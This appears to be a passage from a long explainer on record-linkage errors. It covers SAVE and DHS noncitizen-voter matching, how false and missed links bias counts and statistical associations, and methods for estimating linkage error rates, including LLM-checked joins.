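A citizen can end up on SAVE's list in two ways. The system may have linked her to a noncitizen with the same name, which is a false link, or it may have found her own record, which hasn't been updated since she became a citizen. Either way, she gets the same letter and shows the same passport, and the statistics count both cases as the same kind of error.

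Nel's case almost certainly involves an outdated fact. He moved from South Africa to Texas at eight and became a citizen as a teenager, when his parents naturalized. According to the agency's own fact sheet, SAVE may be unable to confirm the citizenship of people like him. To illustrate a false link, a former Social Security official gave ProPublica the example of two women named Jane Smith, only one of them a citizen. Many states hold only part of each voter's Social Security number, which makes it harder to tell such people apart.

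The two cases also need different remedies. A stricter matching rule, or the full Social Security number, would separate the two Jane Smiths. Neither would help Nel, because his details match his record perfectly. Fixing his case would take a more up-to-date source, such as passport data.

An official can check the identifying details in the federal record to find out which error occurred. If the middle name, birthplace and old addresses match the voter's, the link is right and the citizenship field is probably out of date. Outdated records affect only people who used to be noncitizens, while false links can also affect people who were citizens from birth. None of the counts above separates the two errors, but most of the wrongly flagged voters in these reports are naturalized, which suggests that outdated records are the bigger problem in SAVE. False links could also produce this pattern,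 because naturalized citizens may be more likely than others to share a name with a noncitizen.

A conclusion can be wrong even when the link and the fact are both right. The Georgia State Election Board's *DHS Report* (2026) lists 2,549 "noncitizen registrants" found through SAVE. Groves (2026) reports in *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* that most of them had only applied to register and were never on the rolls.

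### From 250,000 to 185

DHS also compared its own files with the public voter lists of four states that had not used SAVE. In July 2026, DHS's *Preventing Alien Voting* stated that over 250,000 noncitizens "are illegally registered to vote" in California, New Jersey, Nevada and Pennsylvania. In its letter to Nevada, DHS wrote only that "there may be as many as" 15,903 there, the Pahrump Valley Times reports. In August, federal officials told the state that this number was a "ceiling" and that they had identified 185 people so far, according to The Nevada Independent's *Trump admin quietly walks back claim of 16K noncitizens voting in Nevada*.

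DHS said that those 185 had gone through manual review. Nevada replied in September that its records showed all 185 were citizens, Rivas reports in *DHS noncitizen voter claims unravel in Nevada* (Democracy Docket, a news site founded by a Democratic election lawyer). DHS had identified the voters only by voter ID number, and Nevada had recently renumbered its voters, so a number that once belonged to one person might now belong to another. The state asked for names and birth dates, but DHS declined to provide them. It is therefore unclear whether DHS linked the wrong people, relied on outdated immigration records, or was right about some of them.

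### Comparing the number found with the number expected

Before an agent reports any contradictions, it can estimate how many would arise from linkage errors alone. Goel and colleagues made this kind of estimate for double votes, and it is much easier to make for the benefits office. If there are 10,000 links, 1% of them are false, and half of the false links show a job, the agent should expect about 50 contradictions even if every claimant is honest.

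If the search flags 60 cases, linkage error could explain all of them. False links are expected to produce 50 flags, and chance alone could move that number to anywhere between about 36 and 64. If the true precision is 98.8% instead of 99%, the expected number is 60. If the search flags 300 cases, about 250 of them probably have another cause, so the list is worth investigating, although one flag in six is still a false link.

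An agent that doesn't know the precision of its links can measure how often records agree by chance. It shifts every birth date in one file by a week and runs the search again. True matches no longer agree on birth date, so nearly all the links it still finds are accidental. This test misses false links between twins, because their birth dates also stop matching after the shift.

Data from the double-voting study can be used to estimate roughly how many chance matches to expect between very large files. Its 104 million votes form about 5.4 quadrillion pairs, and about 741,000 of those, or 1 in 7 billion, agreed on name and birth date by chance. At that rate, comparing 40 million voters with 20 million immigration records would produce about 110,000 chance matches even if nobody appeared in both files. The real figure could be quite different, because names are distributed differently among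 immigrants. Requiring other details to agree would also remove most chance matches, and DHS told the four states that about 118,000 voters matched on address and Social Security number as well, according to NPR's *Trump’s claims of 250,000 non-U.S. citizens on voter rolls*. But PolitiFact found it unclear what data and methods DHS had used, so outsiders can't work out how many of its 250,000 matches to expect by chance.

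Outdated facts need a separate estimate. Suppose the tax register is six months old and 1% of the claimants have lost a full-time job since then. About 100 correct links will show a job that has already ended. Linkage error therefore explains about 50 of the 300 contradictions, and the age of the register explains about 100. That leaves about 150 claimants who may really be hiding a job, though the calculation doesn't identify which of the 300 they are.

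## How linkage errors bias statistics about groups

A false link in the death check harms the woman whose payments stop. It also adds one to the office's count of deaths and may later distort a study of which claimants die young. In such statistics, linkage errors can cancel out, bias a result in one direction, or make groups appear to differ when they don't.

Doidge and Harron (2019), in *Reflections on modern methods*, offer three questions for working out what the errors will do:

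- Does the existence of a link itself carry meaning?
- Does linkage decide who enters the analysis?
- Can linkage errors split one person into two, or merge two people into one?

How linkage errors bias a statistic depends on what the analyst wants to know as well as on the files, so two analyses of the same linked data can be biased in different ways.

### When the link is the finding

In the death check, the office concludes that a claimant has died if their record is linked to a register entry, whatever else the entry contains. If the office misses a link, it counts a dead claimant as alive, which lowers the total number of deaths. A false link raises the total because the office counts a living claimant as dead.

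Suppose the agent has a recall of 95% and falsely links 0.5% of living claimants. It finds 190 of the 200 dead claimants and adds 49 of the 9,800 living ones, so the office counts 239 deaths where 200 occurred. About a fifth of the people it counts as dead are alive. The false links outnumber the missed ones because there are 49 living claimants for every dead one.

If the agent falsely linked only 0.1% of living claimants, about 10 false links would cancel the 10 missed ones, and the total would be right. But the office would stop paying 10 living people and keep paying 10 dead ones, so a correct total is no evidence that the list is correct.

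An office that knows both error rates can correct the total:

deaths = (links − f × claimants) ÷ (r − f)

Here *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of living claimants with a false link. With 239 links, the formula gives (239 − 50) ÷ 0.945, or 200 deaths. The office will know the rates only roughly. If *f* is between 0.3% and 0.7% and the recall is between 90% and 98%, the true number of deaths is between about 174 and 233. Doidge and Harron note that best and worst cases like these are often enough. The formula corrects only the total, and can't identify which 49 of the linked claimants are alive.

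Some linkage errors don't affect the count. If the agent links a dead claimant to another dead person's entry, it correctly counts him as dead, though probably with the wrong date of death. Similarly, a study of infections in intensive care will still count a child as infected if it misses one of her two infection records.

### When linkage decides who enters the analysis

Doidge and Harron give the example of a study that linked flight records with hospital data to see whether longer flights lead to more blood clots in the legs. The analysis includes only people who appear in both files, so a missed link drops a passenger from the study. A false link can add someone who never went to hospital, with a stranger's diagnosis.

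Linkage errors can also change who is included in an analysis, even when researchers don't treat the presence or absence of a link as data. Suppose researchers look up the birthweights of people in a health study in a national birth register. A missed link leaves a person's birthweight blank, and many analysts drop people with blanks. If linkage misses more people from poor families, and these people were lighter at birth on average, researchers who drop them will overestimate the average birthweight.

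### When linkage can split or merge people

A file of hospital admissions has one record per admission, so the records must be linked before anyone can count the patients. If 900 patients were admitted once and 50 twice, the file has 1,000 admissions for 950 patients, 5.3% of whom were readmitted.

Linkage errors change both how many people appear in a file and what appears to have happened to them. If the system misses 10 of the 50 links, it splits 10 returning patients into 20 people who each came once. The file then seems to hold 960 patients, of whom 4.2% came back. If the system instead makes 10 false links between patients who came once, the file seems to hold 940 patients, of whom 6.4% came back.

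The same problem arises when an analyst pools the clients of two services. Someone who used both services counts twice if the system misses the link, and two different people count as one if it falsely links them. The death check avoids this problem as long as the office's file lists each claimant exactly once, because matching it to the register can't add or remove claimants.

### Why false links weaken associations

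Many studies look for a relationship between variables in two different files. Suppose the benefits office wants to know whether its job training raises wages. Its file has each claimant's hours of training, and the tax file has her weekly wage a year later. Suppose also that each extra hour of training really goes with £2.00 more in weekly wages.

For a correct link, the expected wage is *a* + *b* × hours, where *b* is £2.00. For a false link, the wage belongs to a stranger, so the expected wage is simply the average wage, however many hours the claimant trained. If a share *q* of the links is false, the expected wage on file is:

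(1 − q) × (a + b × hours) + q × average wage

Only the first part changes with the hours of training, so the slope the office measures is (1 − *q*) × *b*. With 10% false links, it measures a true slope of £2.00 as £1.80. If an agent reaches the wage through five joins, each right 98% of the time, about 10% of its links are false.

The same rule appears in work on causal effects. *Causal Record Linkage* (Robach, Hof and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, false links shrink the estimated effect of a treatment in proportion to their share of all links. *Causal Secondary Analysis of Linked Data in the Presence of Mismatch Error* (Slawski, 2025) derives this result for the case where one file holds the treatment and people's background characteristics and the other holds the outcome.

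False links can make a study understate an association, but they often have other effects, including making it overstate one. Understating is also a problem when the study is looking for a drug's side effects, because it could miss them.

### When the rule fails

The rule assumes that a wage linked from the wrong person's record is unrelated to the claimant's hours of training, and that false links are equally common among all claimants.

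The first assumption is doubtful because linkage programs link records that resemble each other. If a program requires two records to share a postcode, a claimant's record can only be falsely linked to a neighbour's. Suppose areas that offer more training also have higher wages, so that even among false links an extra hour of training goes with £3.00 more a week. Then the office measures 0.9 × £2.00 + 0.1 × £3.00, or £2.10, which is more than the true £2.00. If the areas with more training are poorer, and the slope among false links is −£1.00, it measures £1.70. For the same reason, training that has no effect could appear to raise or lower wages.

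The error also depends on which variables each file supplies. In Slawski's simulations, the true effect was 3, and a third of the links were false, concentrated among people for whom the treatment worked best. The simple rule predicts an error of 1, but the error of the uncorrected estimates ranged from 0.28 to 2.61, depending on the method and on whether the second file supplied the outcome, the treatment or the background characteristics.

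But false links don't always bias an estimate much. Slawski also used real data on smokers, in which those who quit gained about 3.4 to 3.5 kg more than those who didn't, after adjusting for their backgrounds. He then scrambled about 15% of the links between the smokers and their background characteristics. The uncorrected estimates averaged 3.3 to 3.4 kg. Quitting and weight gain were in the same file, so the false links could only distort the adjustment.

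### Why stricter linking may not help

One way to reduce false links is to accept only the most certain ones. Rentsch, Harron and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of linkage quality on inferences drawn from analyses*, could test this because they knew the true links. In a rural part of Tanzania, fieldworkers had matched patients' clinic records to a population register with the patients present to settle any doubt. The researchers then used a program to link the records of 405 people newly diagnosed with HIV, and compared the results.

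The study tested whether people diagnosed at a clinic registered for HIV care sooner than people diagnosed during a village survey. The hazard ratio in the table is the clinic group's registration rate divided by the survey group's.

| Score needed for a link | Links | Share of links that are false | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True links | 405 | 0% | 4.98 | 3.34 to 7.42 |
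| Minimum | 405 | 39% | 2.76 | 1.73 to 4.41 |
| Low | 359 | 35% | 3.32 | 2.00 to 5.51 |
| Medium | 235 | 26% | 2.37 | 0.96 to 5.87 |
| High | 106 | 10% | 1.70 | 0.17 to 16.87 |

The dilution rule works well in the second row. It applies roughly to the logarithm of the hazard ratio, which fell to 63% of its true value when 61% of the links were correct. At the high threshold, 90% of the links were correct, so the rule predicts a hazard ratio of about 4.2. But the program's links gave 1.70, which was further from the true value than the result at any other threshold.

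With only 106 people left, chance could explain that gap. But Rentsch and colleagues also found that missed matches were more likely than correct links to involve someone diagnosed at a clinic, so stricter thresholds changed who was in the study. They concluded that no threshold gave an unbiased answer.

Robach and colleagues explain that this happens because a program can give its highest confidence scores to people with unusual details, so a strict threshold selects unusual people. They tested this on data from a long-running study of American women's health, in which two files had 1,194 women in common. With the true links, taking up exercise lowered the level of a hormone by about 18 units. At a fairly strict cutoff of 0.82, which left about 10% false links, the better estimates were close to this. At 0.95, there were fewer false links, but the same estimates wrongly showed an increase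 of about 15 units.

An analyst who keeps only the links a reviewer has confirmed faces the same problem. In Slawski's simulations, estimates that used only correct links were still off by 0.48 when the true effect was 3, because some kinds of people were harder to link than others.

### Why confidence intervals don't reveal the problem

The standard formula for a confidence interval has no term for false or missed links, so the interval can be narrow but centered far from the true value.

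Suppose the benefits office uses its 239 apparent deaths to estimate the death rate among people like its claimants. It gets 2.39%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1% to 2.7%, which excludes the true rate of 2.0%. With ten times as many claimants and the same error rates, the interval narrows to between 2.3% and 2.5%, so the office becomes more certain of a wrong estimate. In the Tanzanian study, too, the interval at the minimum threshold had an upper limit of 4.41, below the hazard ratio of 4.98 from the true links.

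The formula also leaves out uncertainty about which links are right. If a claimant could match either of two tax records, the wage in the analysis depends on which one the agent picked. Another agent could reasonably pick the other record and get a different slope with an interval about as wide.

In *Regression Analysis After Bipartite Bayesian Record Linkage*, Hu and Reiter (2025) simulated pairs of files with 500 people each, half of them in both files, and put errors in three of the four fields used for linking. They generated hundreds of plausible sets of links, estimated a slope from each, and combined the results into an interval that should have contained the true slope 90% of the time. When the relationship between the variables in the two files was strong, it did so only 40% of the time. Even an interval that allows for uncertainty about the links can miss the true slope, because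 every plausible set of links contains false ones that pull the estimate towards zero.

### Who gets missed

If linkage errors were equally common in every group, measured differences between groups would usually be smaller than the true ones but keep their direction. Suppose 2% of claimants in one region have died and 1% in another, and the agent makes errors at the same rates as in the death check in both regions. The office will measure 2.39% and 1.45%, so the first region's death rate will appear to be 1.65 times the second's, when it is actually twice as high.

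Linkage errors can reverse a comparison between groups when the error rates differ. Suppose the true death rate is 2.2% among claimants whose names clerks often misspell and 2.0% among everyone else, and the agent finds 80% of the deaths in the first group and 95% in the second. If it also falsely links 0.5% of living claimants in each group to death records, the office will measure death rates of 2.25% and 2.39%, so the group with the higher true rate will appear to have the lower one.

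Large-scale evidence from Brazil shows that linkage favours some groups. The 100 Million Brazilian Cohort contains 131 million people whose families applied for social assistance. It shares no identifier with the country's health records, so researchers link people by name, mother's name, date of birth, sex and municipality. *Biases arising from linked administrative data for epidemiological research* (Shaw, Harron and colleagues, 2022) reports on a linkage between the cohort and national birth records. The people who were linked tended to be better educated and have better living conditions, and were more likely to be White and to live in towns.

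Almost every infant in the cohort should have a birth record, so most unlinked infants either have a record that the linkage missed or were never registered. The share of infants linked to a birth record rose from 39% in 2001 to 80% in 2015. Linkage is difficult partly because many babies don't have a name yet when the record is made. In 2015, 87% of birth records had no valid name for the baby.

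A low overall error rate can hide such differences. When researchers linked the cohort to tuberculosis records, they checked 30,000 possible pairs by hand. At the best cutoff, 8.9% of the links were false and the program missed 7.5% of the matches. Those figures don't show whether the missed matches mostly involved poor or rural patients.

A policy can also affect how well linkage works for the people it reaches. Officials update the cohort's records every two years for people who receive benefits, but not necessarily for people who have stopped receiving them. Recipients are therefore probably easier to link to a death record. Suppose recipients and former recipients die at the same rate, but linkage finds 95% of recipients' deaths and 85% of former recipients'. Recipients will appear to die 12% more often, and a study might conclude that the benefits are harmful. Shaw and colleagues suggest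 that linking everyone by their original records may sometimes be better, because although it produces more errors overall, it spreads them more evenly.

Similar patterns appear outside Brazil. Harron and colleagues report that data quality has varied with age, sex, ethnicity and health in different studies, and that this can lower match rates among vulnerable or deprived people. In the Tanzanian study, false links were more common among younger people and those who lived in rural areas or far from the clinic.

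Language models could narrow some of these gaps, since they handle names in different languages and alphabets better. But even the best program in Dasanaike's tests did much worse on such names than on American voters. The tests don't give an error rate for any group of people, because they included names of places and organizations and the task was harder in other ways. But they suggest that an accuracy figure from American voter files may be too high for people whose names appear in different scripts in different offices' records.

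### Correcting the results

Statisticians have several ways to correct for linkage errors. The simplest is to divide the measured slope by 1 − *q*, which turns £1.80 back into £2.00. This works only if the dilution rule holds and the analyst knows *q*. If *q* is 20% but the analyst assumes 10%, the measured slope is £1.60 and the correction raises it only to £1.78.

*Weighted estimating equations* are a more flexible version of this. The analyst divides the records into blocks, such as postcodes, within which false links occur at random. In a block with 10% false links, the wage on a claimant's record should equal 90% of the wage the model predicts for her plus 10% of the average prediction for the others in the block. The analyst then finds the slope that makes these mixtures best match the recorded wages. According to Slawski, the main drawback is that the analyst needs an error rate for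 every block.

*Multiple imputation* treats the true links as missing data. The computer draws many plausible sets of links, and the analyst runs the same analysis on each and averages the estimates. The variance of that average is the mean variance within each analysis plus slightly more than the variance between the estimates. Suppose five sets of links give slopes of 1.7, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8 and 1.9, each with a standard error of 0.05. The combined slope is 1.8, with a standard error of 0.09. The interval is nearly twice as wide as it would be from a single set of links, but the slope is no closer to 2.0.

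Hu and Reiter therefore add another step. Within each set of links, an algorithm estimates which ones are false from how well they fit the relationship under study. If a claimant's wage is far from what her training predicts, her link counts for less. With this step, the 90% intervals contained the true slope about 90% of the time. The method requires either a confidence score for each link or a set of links known to be true. When the relationship is weak, those known links must be accurate.

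*Joint Bayesian models* estimate the links and the relationship together. The computer draws a set of links that fits the current estimate of the slope, then a slope that fits those links, and repeats this thousands of times. If two tax records match a claimant equally well, the one with the more plausible wage is more likely to be linked. Kamat and Gutman report that this improves the links when the association is strong and the model is right. The method takes a lot of computing and requires either both complete files or a probability for every possible pair.

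Any method that uses the expected result to judge the links risks confirming that result. Robach and colleagues call this confirmation bias. If the office assumes that training raises wages, it will tend to discount links that show trained claimants earning little, even when those links are correct. An agent that rejects a link because "a trained electrician wouldn't earn so little" does the same thing informally.

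The newest methods deal with causal effects. Slawski's method handles a file that someone else has already linked. It treats the file as a mixture of true and false links and estimates the chance that each link is false. In simulations with a third of the links false, this removed almost all the bias when the model of the outcome was right, although the estimates varied about 1.6 times as much as with perfect links. When that model was wrong, the estimates were off by 6% to 14%. Hand-checking a sample of 1,000 of the 10,000 links removed nearly all of this bias too, but made the estimates vary about six times as much. The method also assumes that the checker never makes a mistake.

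Robach and colleagues focus on the bias that arises because strict linking selects unusual people. One of their corrections estimates how the treatment affects different kinds of people in the linked sample, then predicts its effect for everyone in the original file. In their simulation, this removed about 90% of the bias. It can't correct the dilution from false links, so they recommend first finding a strict cutoff at which the linked people still resemble those in the original file and each group is large enough to analyze. If no cutoff keeps the share of false links acceptably low, they advise caution or giving up on the causal question.

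None of these methods is safe if linkage depends on something that neither file records. For example, people hiding from a violent partner may give false addresses, which can prevent their records from being linked. If they also earn less for reasons that the files don't show, the analyst can't adjust for their absence from the linked data.

### What an agent has to pass on

Each correction needs information that an agent often throws away.

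| Correction | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|
| Correcting a count | The recall and the share of non-matching people with a false link |
| Weighted estimating equations | The share of false links in each block |
| Multiple imputation | Many plausible sets of links, or the candidates and probabilities needed to draw them |
| Joint Bayesian model | Both complete files, or a probability for every possible pair |
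| Mixture model | Details that help predict which links are false, such as a confidence score |
| Audit-sample correction | A random sample of links that someone has checked |
| Adjusting for unusual linked people | The characteristics of everyone in the original file, linked or not |

A standard database join returns only the records that matched, without showing how reliable each link is or who is missing. Some human-run linkage services provide more information. Harron and colleagues report that the service that links English hospital records gives researchers a rank for each link, based on which identifiers agreed. An institute in Ontario reports the outcome of each linkage step and can attach a match weight to every record. Shaw and colleagues recommend also describing the records that were too incomplete to link. They add that linkers should plan all this in advance, because a large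 linkage may be too expensive to run twice.

An agent that both links and analyses the records has access to both original files, so it could fit a joint model, or at least save what someone else would need to fit one. Many researchers can't fit such a model because they see only the linked file.

For the death check, the agent should pass on the probability and evidence behind each of the 239 links. The office also needs to know the age, sex and region of the 9,761 claimants without a link, and which fields are missing from their records. If privacy rules prevent the agent from passing on individual records, Harron and colleagues suggest providing totals for each group. The office should interpret those totals carefully, because a group with few links may have had few deaths or many missed ones.

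## How to estimate the error rate of a set of links

Most corrections for linkage error start from an error rate, which can't be determined from the links alone. Doidge, Christen and Harron (2021) point out in *Quality assessment in data linkage* that if a method could identify every false link, the linkage program would already be using it. Existing methods catch only some of the errors, or estimate how many there are without showing which links are wrong. Winkler, in *Automatically Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rates*, offers a method for files whose matches are clearly distinct from other pairs. He argues that the general problem is probably unsolvable without some pairs already known to be matches or non-matches.

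So each method has to use information from outside the links. This table, adapted from one by Doidge and Harron, lists what each can show.

| Method | False links | Missed links | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled subset | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negative controls | Yes | No | For false links |
| Implausible links | A minimum | No | For false links |
| Linked against unlinked records | No | If every record should link | For missed links |
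| Outside totals | A hint | A hint | A hint |

### Labelled records and negative controls

A labelled subset is a group of records whose true matches are already known, usually because they carry an identifier that the other records lack. The analyst links them by the usual method, without using that identifier, and then counts the errors.

In *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data*, Harron, Doidge and colleagues (2017) estimated the error rate for a linkage of mothers' and babies' hospital records in England. The national data don't show which baby belongs to which mother, but 15 maternity units kept the mother's and baby's NHS numbers on one record, which gave the true match for 72,817 babies. The program linked 71,884 of them to the right mother and 636 to the wrong one, and left 297 unlinked. So 0.9% of the links were false, and recall was 98.7%.

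The labels also showed which babies' records were more prone to linkage errors. Twins and other multiple births made up 3% of the correct links but 20% of the false ones. Gestational age was missing for 12% of the correctly linked babies, 64% of the falsely linked ones and 79% of the unlinked ones.

An error rate estimated from a labelled subset is misleading when the subset's records are better than the rest. A maternity unit that records both NHS numbers may record everything else carefully too. The researchers also left out pairs whose labels were uncertain, and those may have been the hardest to link.

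Negative controls are records that should never link. *Assessing data linkage quality in cohort studies* (Harron, Doidge and Goldstein, 2020) describes a study that linked prisoners to a death register. Prisoners still in prison at the end of the period were alive, so none of them should have had a link, but 23 of the 7,558 (0.3%) did.

That figure is the share of living people with a false link, not the share of links that are false. If the benefits office had the same rate and also linked 88% of its dead claimants, about one link in seven would be false.

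The office's negative controls could be claimants who came in for an interview after the last death in the register. Their addresses on file are probably more recent than other claimants', which makes them easier to tell apart from dead people with the same name, so the test may underestimate the error rate. Shifting every birth date by a week, as described earlier, lets the office use the whole file as negative controls.

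### Implausible links, unlinked records and outside totals

Some links are visibly wrong because the combined record shows, for example, a man having a caesarean, a patient receiving treatment after her death, or one person entering two distant hospitals on the same day. Analysts can count such links without seeing anyone's name. Doidge and Harron call them the "tip of the iceberg" because many other false links join records that don't conflict.

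An analyst can scale up the count if she knows what share of false links would show a conflict. For example, if a program ignores sex, so that about half of its false links join a man to a woman, then 20 such links imply about 40 false links in all. The people who did the linking often remove implausible links before they release the file, and the count will then be far too low.

A link that looks impossible may still be correct. If the register says that a claimant died before she first applied for benefits, someone may be claiming in a dead woman's name, which is the kind of case the office is looking for.

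When every record in a file should have a match, the unlinked records are missed links, and comparing them with the linked records shows which groups the program misses. A record linked to the wrong person is also a missed link, but it doesn't appear among the unlinked records. In the maternity data, 933 babies lacked a link to their own mother but only 297 of them were unlinked, so counting unlinked records would have found about a third of the missed links.

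The comparison fails for the death check. Most claimants are alive and should have no link, and those who have died will be older and sicker than the rest even if the agent makes no errors. The office can still compare records that have complete identifiers with records that are missing some. If birth dates are missing more often for claimants born abroad, the agent probably misses more deaths among them.

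Comparing the agent's results with outside totals provides the weakest evidence. Suppose mortality tables predict about 200 deaths among people of the claimants' ages. If the agent reports 400, something is wrong. If it reports 200, false and missed links may be cancelling out. If it reports 239, the claimants may be in worse health than the people in the tables.

### Checking a random sample of links

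The most direct way to find false links is to draw links at random and investigate them. By the rule of three, finding no errors in a sample of 300 puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. If 1% of the links were false, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The sample has to come from the whole set, because the first 300 rows of a file sorted by match weight are probably the best links in it.

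A random sample spends most of its effort on easy links. Suppose the office has 10,000 links, of which 9,000 have high match weights and 1,000 are near the cutoff. It can sample the two groups, or strata, separately:

| Stratum | Links | Checked | Errors found | Estimated false links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High match weight | 9,000 | 300 | 1 (0.33%) | 30 |
| Near the cutoff | 1,000 | 200 | 30 (15%) | 150 |
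| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 31 | 180 (1.8%) |

The estimated error rate is 1.8%. Dividing the 31 errors by the 500 checks would give 6.2%, which is far too high because the sample deliberately includes a larger share of doubtful links than the full set does.

The standard error of the estimate, which is the typical size of its sampling error, is about 37 false links. A simple random sample of 500 links would include only about 50 from near the cutoff, where most of the errors are. It would include about nine errors in total, and the standard error would be about 58 false links. A simple random sample would need more than 1,100 links to match the stratified sample's standard error.

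However, the estimate of 30 false links in the first stratum depends on a single error in a sample of 300. The 95% confidence interval for that error rate goes up to about 1.8%, so there could be as many as 165 false links among the stratum's 9,000.

To divide the checks well, the office can use *Neyman allocation*, which samples each stratum in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the outcome within it. Here that gives 296 and 204 checks, almost exactly the split in the table. But the formula depends on the error rates that the office is trying to find. *Pilot Samples for Estimation of Linkage Error* (Thomson and Wray, 2026), from the UK's Office for National Statistics, suggests that reviewers start with about 30 pairs per stratum and use the results to allocate the rest. In the paper's comparison, this gave a margin of error of 0.85 percentage points, against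 0.93 with sampling proportional to stratum size, a modest gain equivalent to about 20% more reviews. *QUAIL* (Linaker, Maizey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automates much of this work, including the confidence intervals.

A reviewer can also keep sampling until they find a fixed number of errors. Smith, Gammon and colleagues (2016), in *Sampling Procedures for Assessing Accuracy of Record Linkage*, recommend this when nobody has a reasonable guess at the error rates and only an overall figure is needed. For a standard error of a tenth of the estimate, the reviewer needs to find about 100 errors. At an error rate of 1.8%, that takes around 5,600 checks.

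Often the office only needs to know whether a batch of links is good enough to use. *Sampling-Based Clerical Review Methods in Probabilistic Linking* (2011), a research paper from the Australian Bureau of Statistics, proposes using *acceptance sampling*, a technique from factory inspection, to decide this with much less clerical review. It also proposes using sampling to set the range of match weights within which reviewers inspect pairs.

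Suppose a reviewer checks 60 links from each batch, accepts the batch if at most one is false, and otherwise inspects all of it. A batch with 1% false links passes 88% of the time, one with 5% passes 19% of the time, and one with 10% passes about 1% of the time. The reviewer learns much less about the error rate than a larger sample would show, but 60 checks are enough to catch most batches with 5% or more false links.

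All these calculations assume that the reviewer is right. A later paper from the same bureau, *Measuring Precision for Deterministic and Probabilistic Record Linkage* (2015), warns that reviewers are sometimes wrong.

### Looking for missed links

A sample of links can't be used to estimate the number of missed links, because it contains none. The office could check all 10,000 of its links, find every one correct, and still have missed half the deaths.

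Estimating the error rate of a set of links requires checking rejected pairs as well as accepted ones, because some rejected pairs are missed links. *A Simple Sampling Method for Estimating the Accuracy of Large Scale Record Linkage Projects*, by Boyd, Guiver and colleagues, describes a way to do this. All compared pairs are sorted by match weight into bands one point wide, and reviewers check 100 pairs from each band, including the bands below the cutoff. Multiplying the share of matches in each sample by the size of its band gives the estimated number of true matches in that band, and from these numbers both false and missed links can be estimated. In a test on 495,369 artificial records of 47,337 people, where the true matches were known, the estimates of precision and recall were relatively close to the true values.

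Missed links are hard to find in real files without such bands. Smith and colleagues re-ran the matching of the 2011 census of England and Wales to a follow-up survey by computer, and used the original human-checked results as the truth. Of the program's 619,458 links, 0.22%, or about 1,400, were false. The program also rejected just over 4 million pairs, of which 0.4%, or about 16,000, were matches. A simple random sample of 500 rejected pairs would find about two of these missed links, and each one found would stand for about 8,000 missed links in the estimate.

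Matches were more common among pairs that scored just below the cutoff and among people with no recorded age or sex, so Smith and colleagues recommend stratifying the sample by such details. They also exclude some pairs from the sample, such as a man paired with a woman, because so few could be matches.

This is sensible, but it assumes that the pairs never compared contain no matches, which the sample can't test. The census program compared only records with the same postcode, so the 16,000 excludes anyone whose two records gave different postcodes. For the benefits office, nearly all of the 10 billion pairs are excluded. If one in a billion of those is a match, the agent has missed 10 of the 200 deaths, and no sample of practical size would find any of them.

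Known matches avoid this problem because the analyst doesn't have to search for them. The prison study had 311 people known to have died in prison, and the program linked 275 of them (88%) to the death register. Harron and colleagues note that this measures how often the study correctly recorded a prisoner as dead, not how often it found the right death record, since a link to another person's death would count as a success.

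The benefits office may not have 311 known deaths to test against, but it can create test cases. It copies 300 entries from the register, turns them into fictitious claimants, and adds the kinds of errors that real files contain, such as misspelled surnames, swapped dates and old addresses. If the agent links 270 of them to the right entry, its recall is about 90%, give or take three or four percentage points.

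Planted records measure recall only for the errors that somebody thought to plant, at the rates they chose. Planting many at once can also distort the test. If the office adds 300 matches to a file that had 200, a program that estimates the base rate from the data will accept weaker evidence than usual. The office should therefore plant a few records at a time over many runs.

### A complicated sample can be worse than a simple one

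In *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review*, Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues (2026) try to direct reviewers to the records that cause the most uncertainty. Besides the match weight, their design uses two measures for each record. *Matchability* is the probability, according to the linkage model, that the record matches any of its candidates. *Conditional perplexity* is the effective number of plausible candidates, assuming the record matches one of them. A record with two equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 2, and one whose candidates have probabilities of 90% and 10% has about 1.4.

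The design divides pairs into strata by match probability, which fields agree, ambiguity and gender, then samples more heavily where records are ambiguous. Lam and colleagues tested it on a public dataset of 50,000 historical records with known matches. The dataset yielded 478,307 candidate pairs, about 48% of which were matches.

The estimates of the overall match rate are poor. A sample of 109,479 pairs, or 22.9% of the total, was off by 4.24 percentage points on average. A smaller version with 34,263 pairs was off by 9.32 points. A simple random sample of 600 pairs would be within about 4 points of the true rate 95% of the time.

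Chance can't explain errors this large in samples of this size, and the errors barely changed across five runs. This suggests a bias in the sampling or the calculation, although the paper describes the estimates as unbiased in theory and the larger design's results as accurate. The worst run of that design was off by 4.28 points. The test used the true answers in place of human decisions, so reviewers' mistakes would add further error.

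The design did much better in the two tenths of pairs most likely to match, where even the cheaper version was off by about half a point or less. An office could still use it to check its strongest links. The ambiguity measures are also reasonable for finding difficult records. But oversampling those records is a different task from estimating an overall error rate, and anyone who combines the two should first test the whole procedure on data with known answers.

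The same test shows why an analyst can't just add up the model's probabilities. In the sixth of ten groups ordered by match probability, the model's average probability was 0.02, but 71% of the pairs were matches. Adding up the probabilities for all the pairs would put the match rate at about 28%. The design also used these probabilities to decide how many pairs to check in each stratum.

### A precision guarantee for joins by language models

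An agent joining two tables can't wait for a survey of 500 links by a human reviewer. Guan, Ge and He (2026), in *UBER-JOIN*, have a language model do the checking and build the statistics into the join itself. The user sets a target for precision and a budget in dollars. The program then works in batches:

1. The language model reads some sample rows and writes a small program to join the tables, for instance by rearranging names or expanding abbreviations. Running that program costs nothing and produces a batch of candidate links.
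2. The model judges a random sample of up to 100 links from the batch.
3. From the verdicts, Uber-Join calculates a cautious lower limit for the number of correct links in the batch.
4. It accepts the batch if the lower limit for *all* accepted links, including the new ones, stays at or above the target. Otherwise it may judge more of the batch before rejecting it.

In a worked example with two lists of hospitals and smaller samples, the first batch has 100 links, and the model approves all 40 that it checks. The lower limit on the number of correct links is 93, so the batch meets a 90% target. In another batch, the model approves only 12 of 40, and Uber-Join rejects the batch but keeps those 12 links.

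Every check has some chance of being wrong, so the chance of at least one error grows over a long run. Uber-Join therefore allows each new sampled batch half the error probability of the one before, which keeps the total from exceeding 10%. Guan and colleagues prove that, if the model's verdicts are correct, the final precision meets the target with at least 90% probability, however many batches there are.

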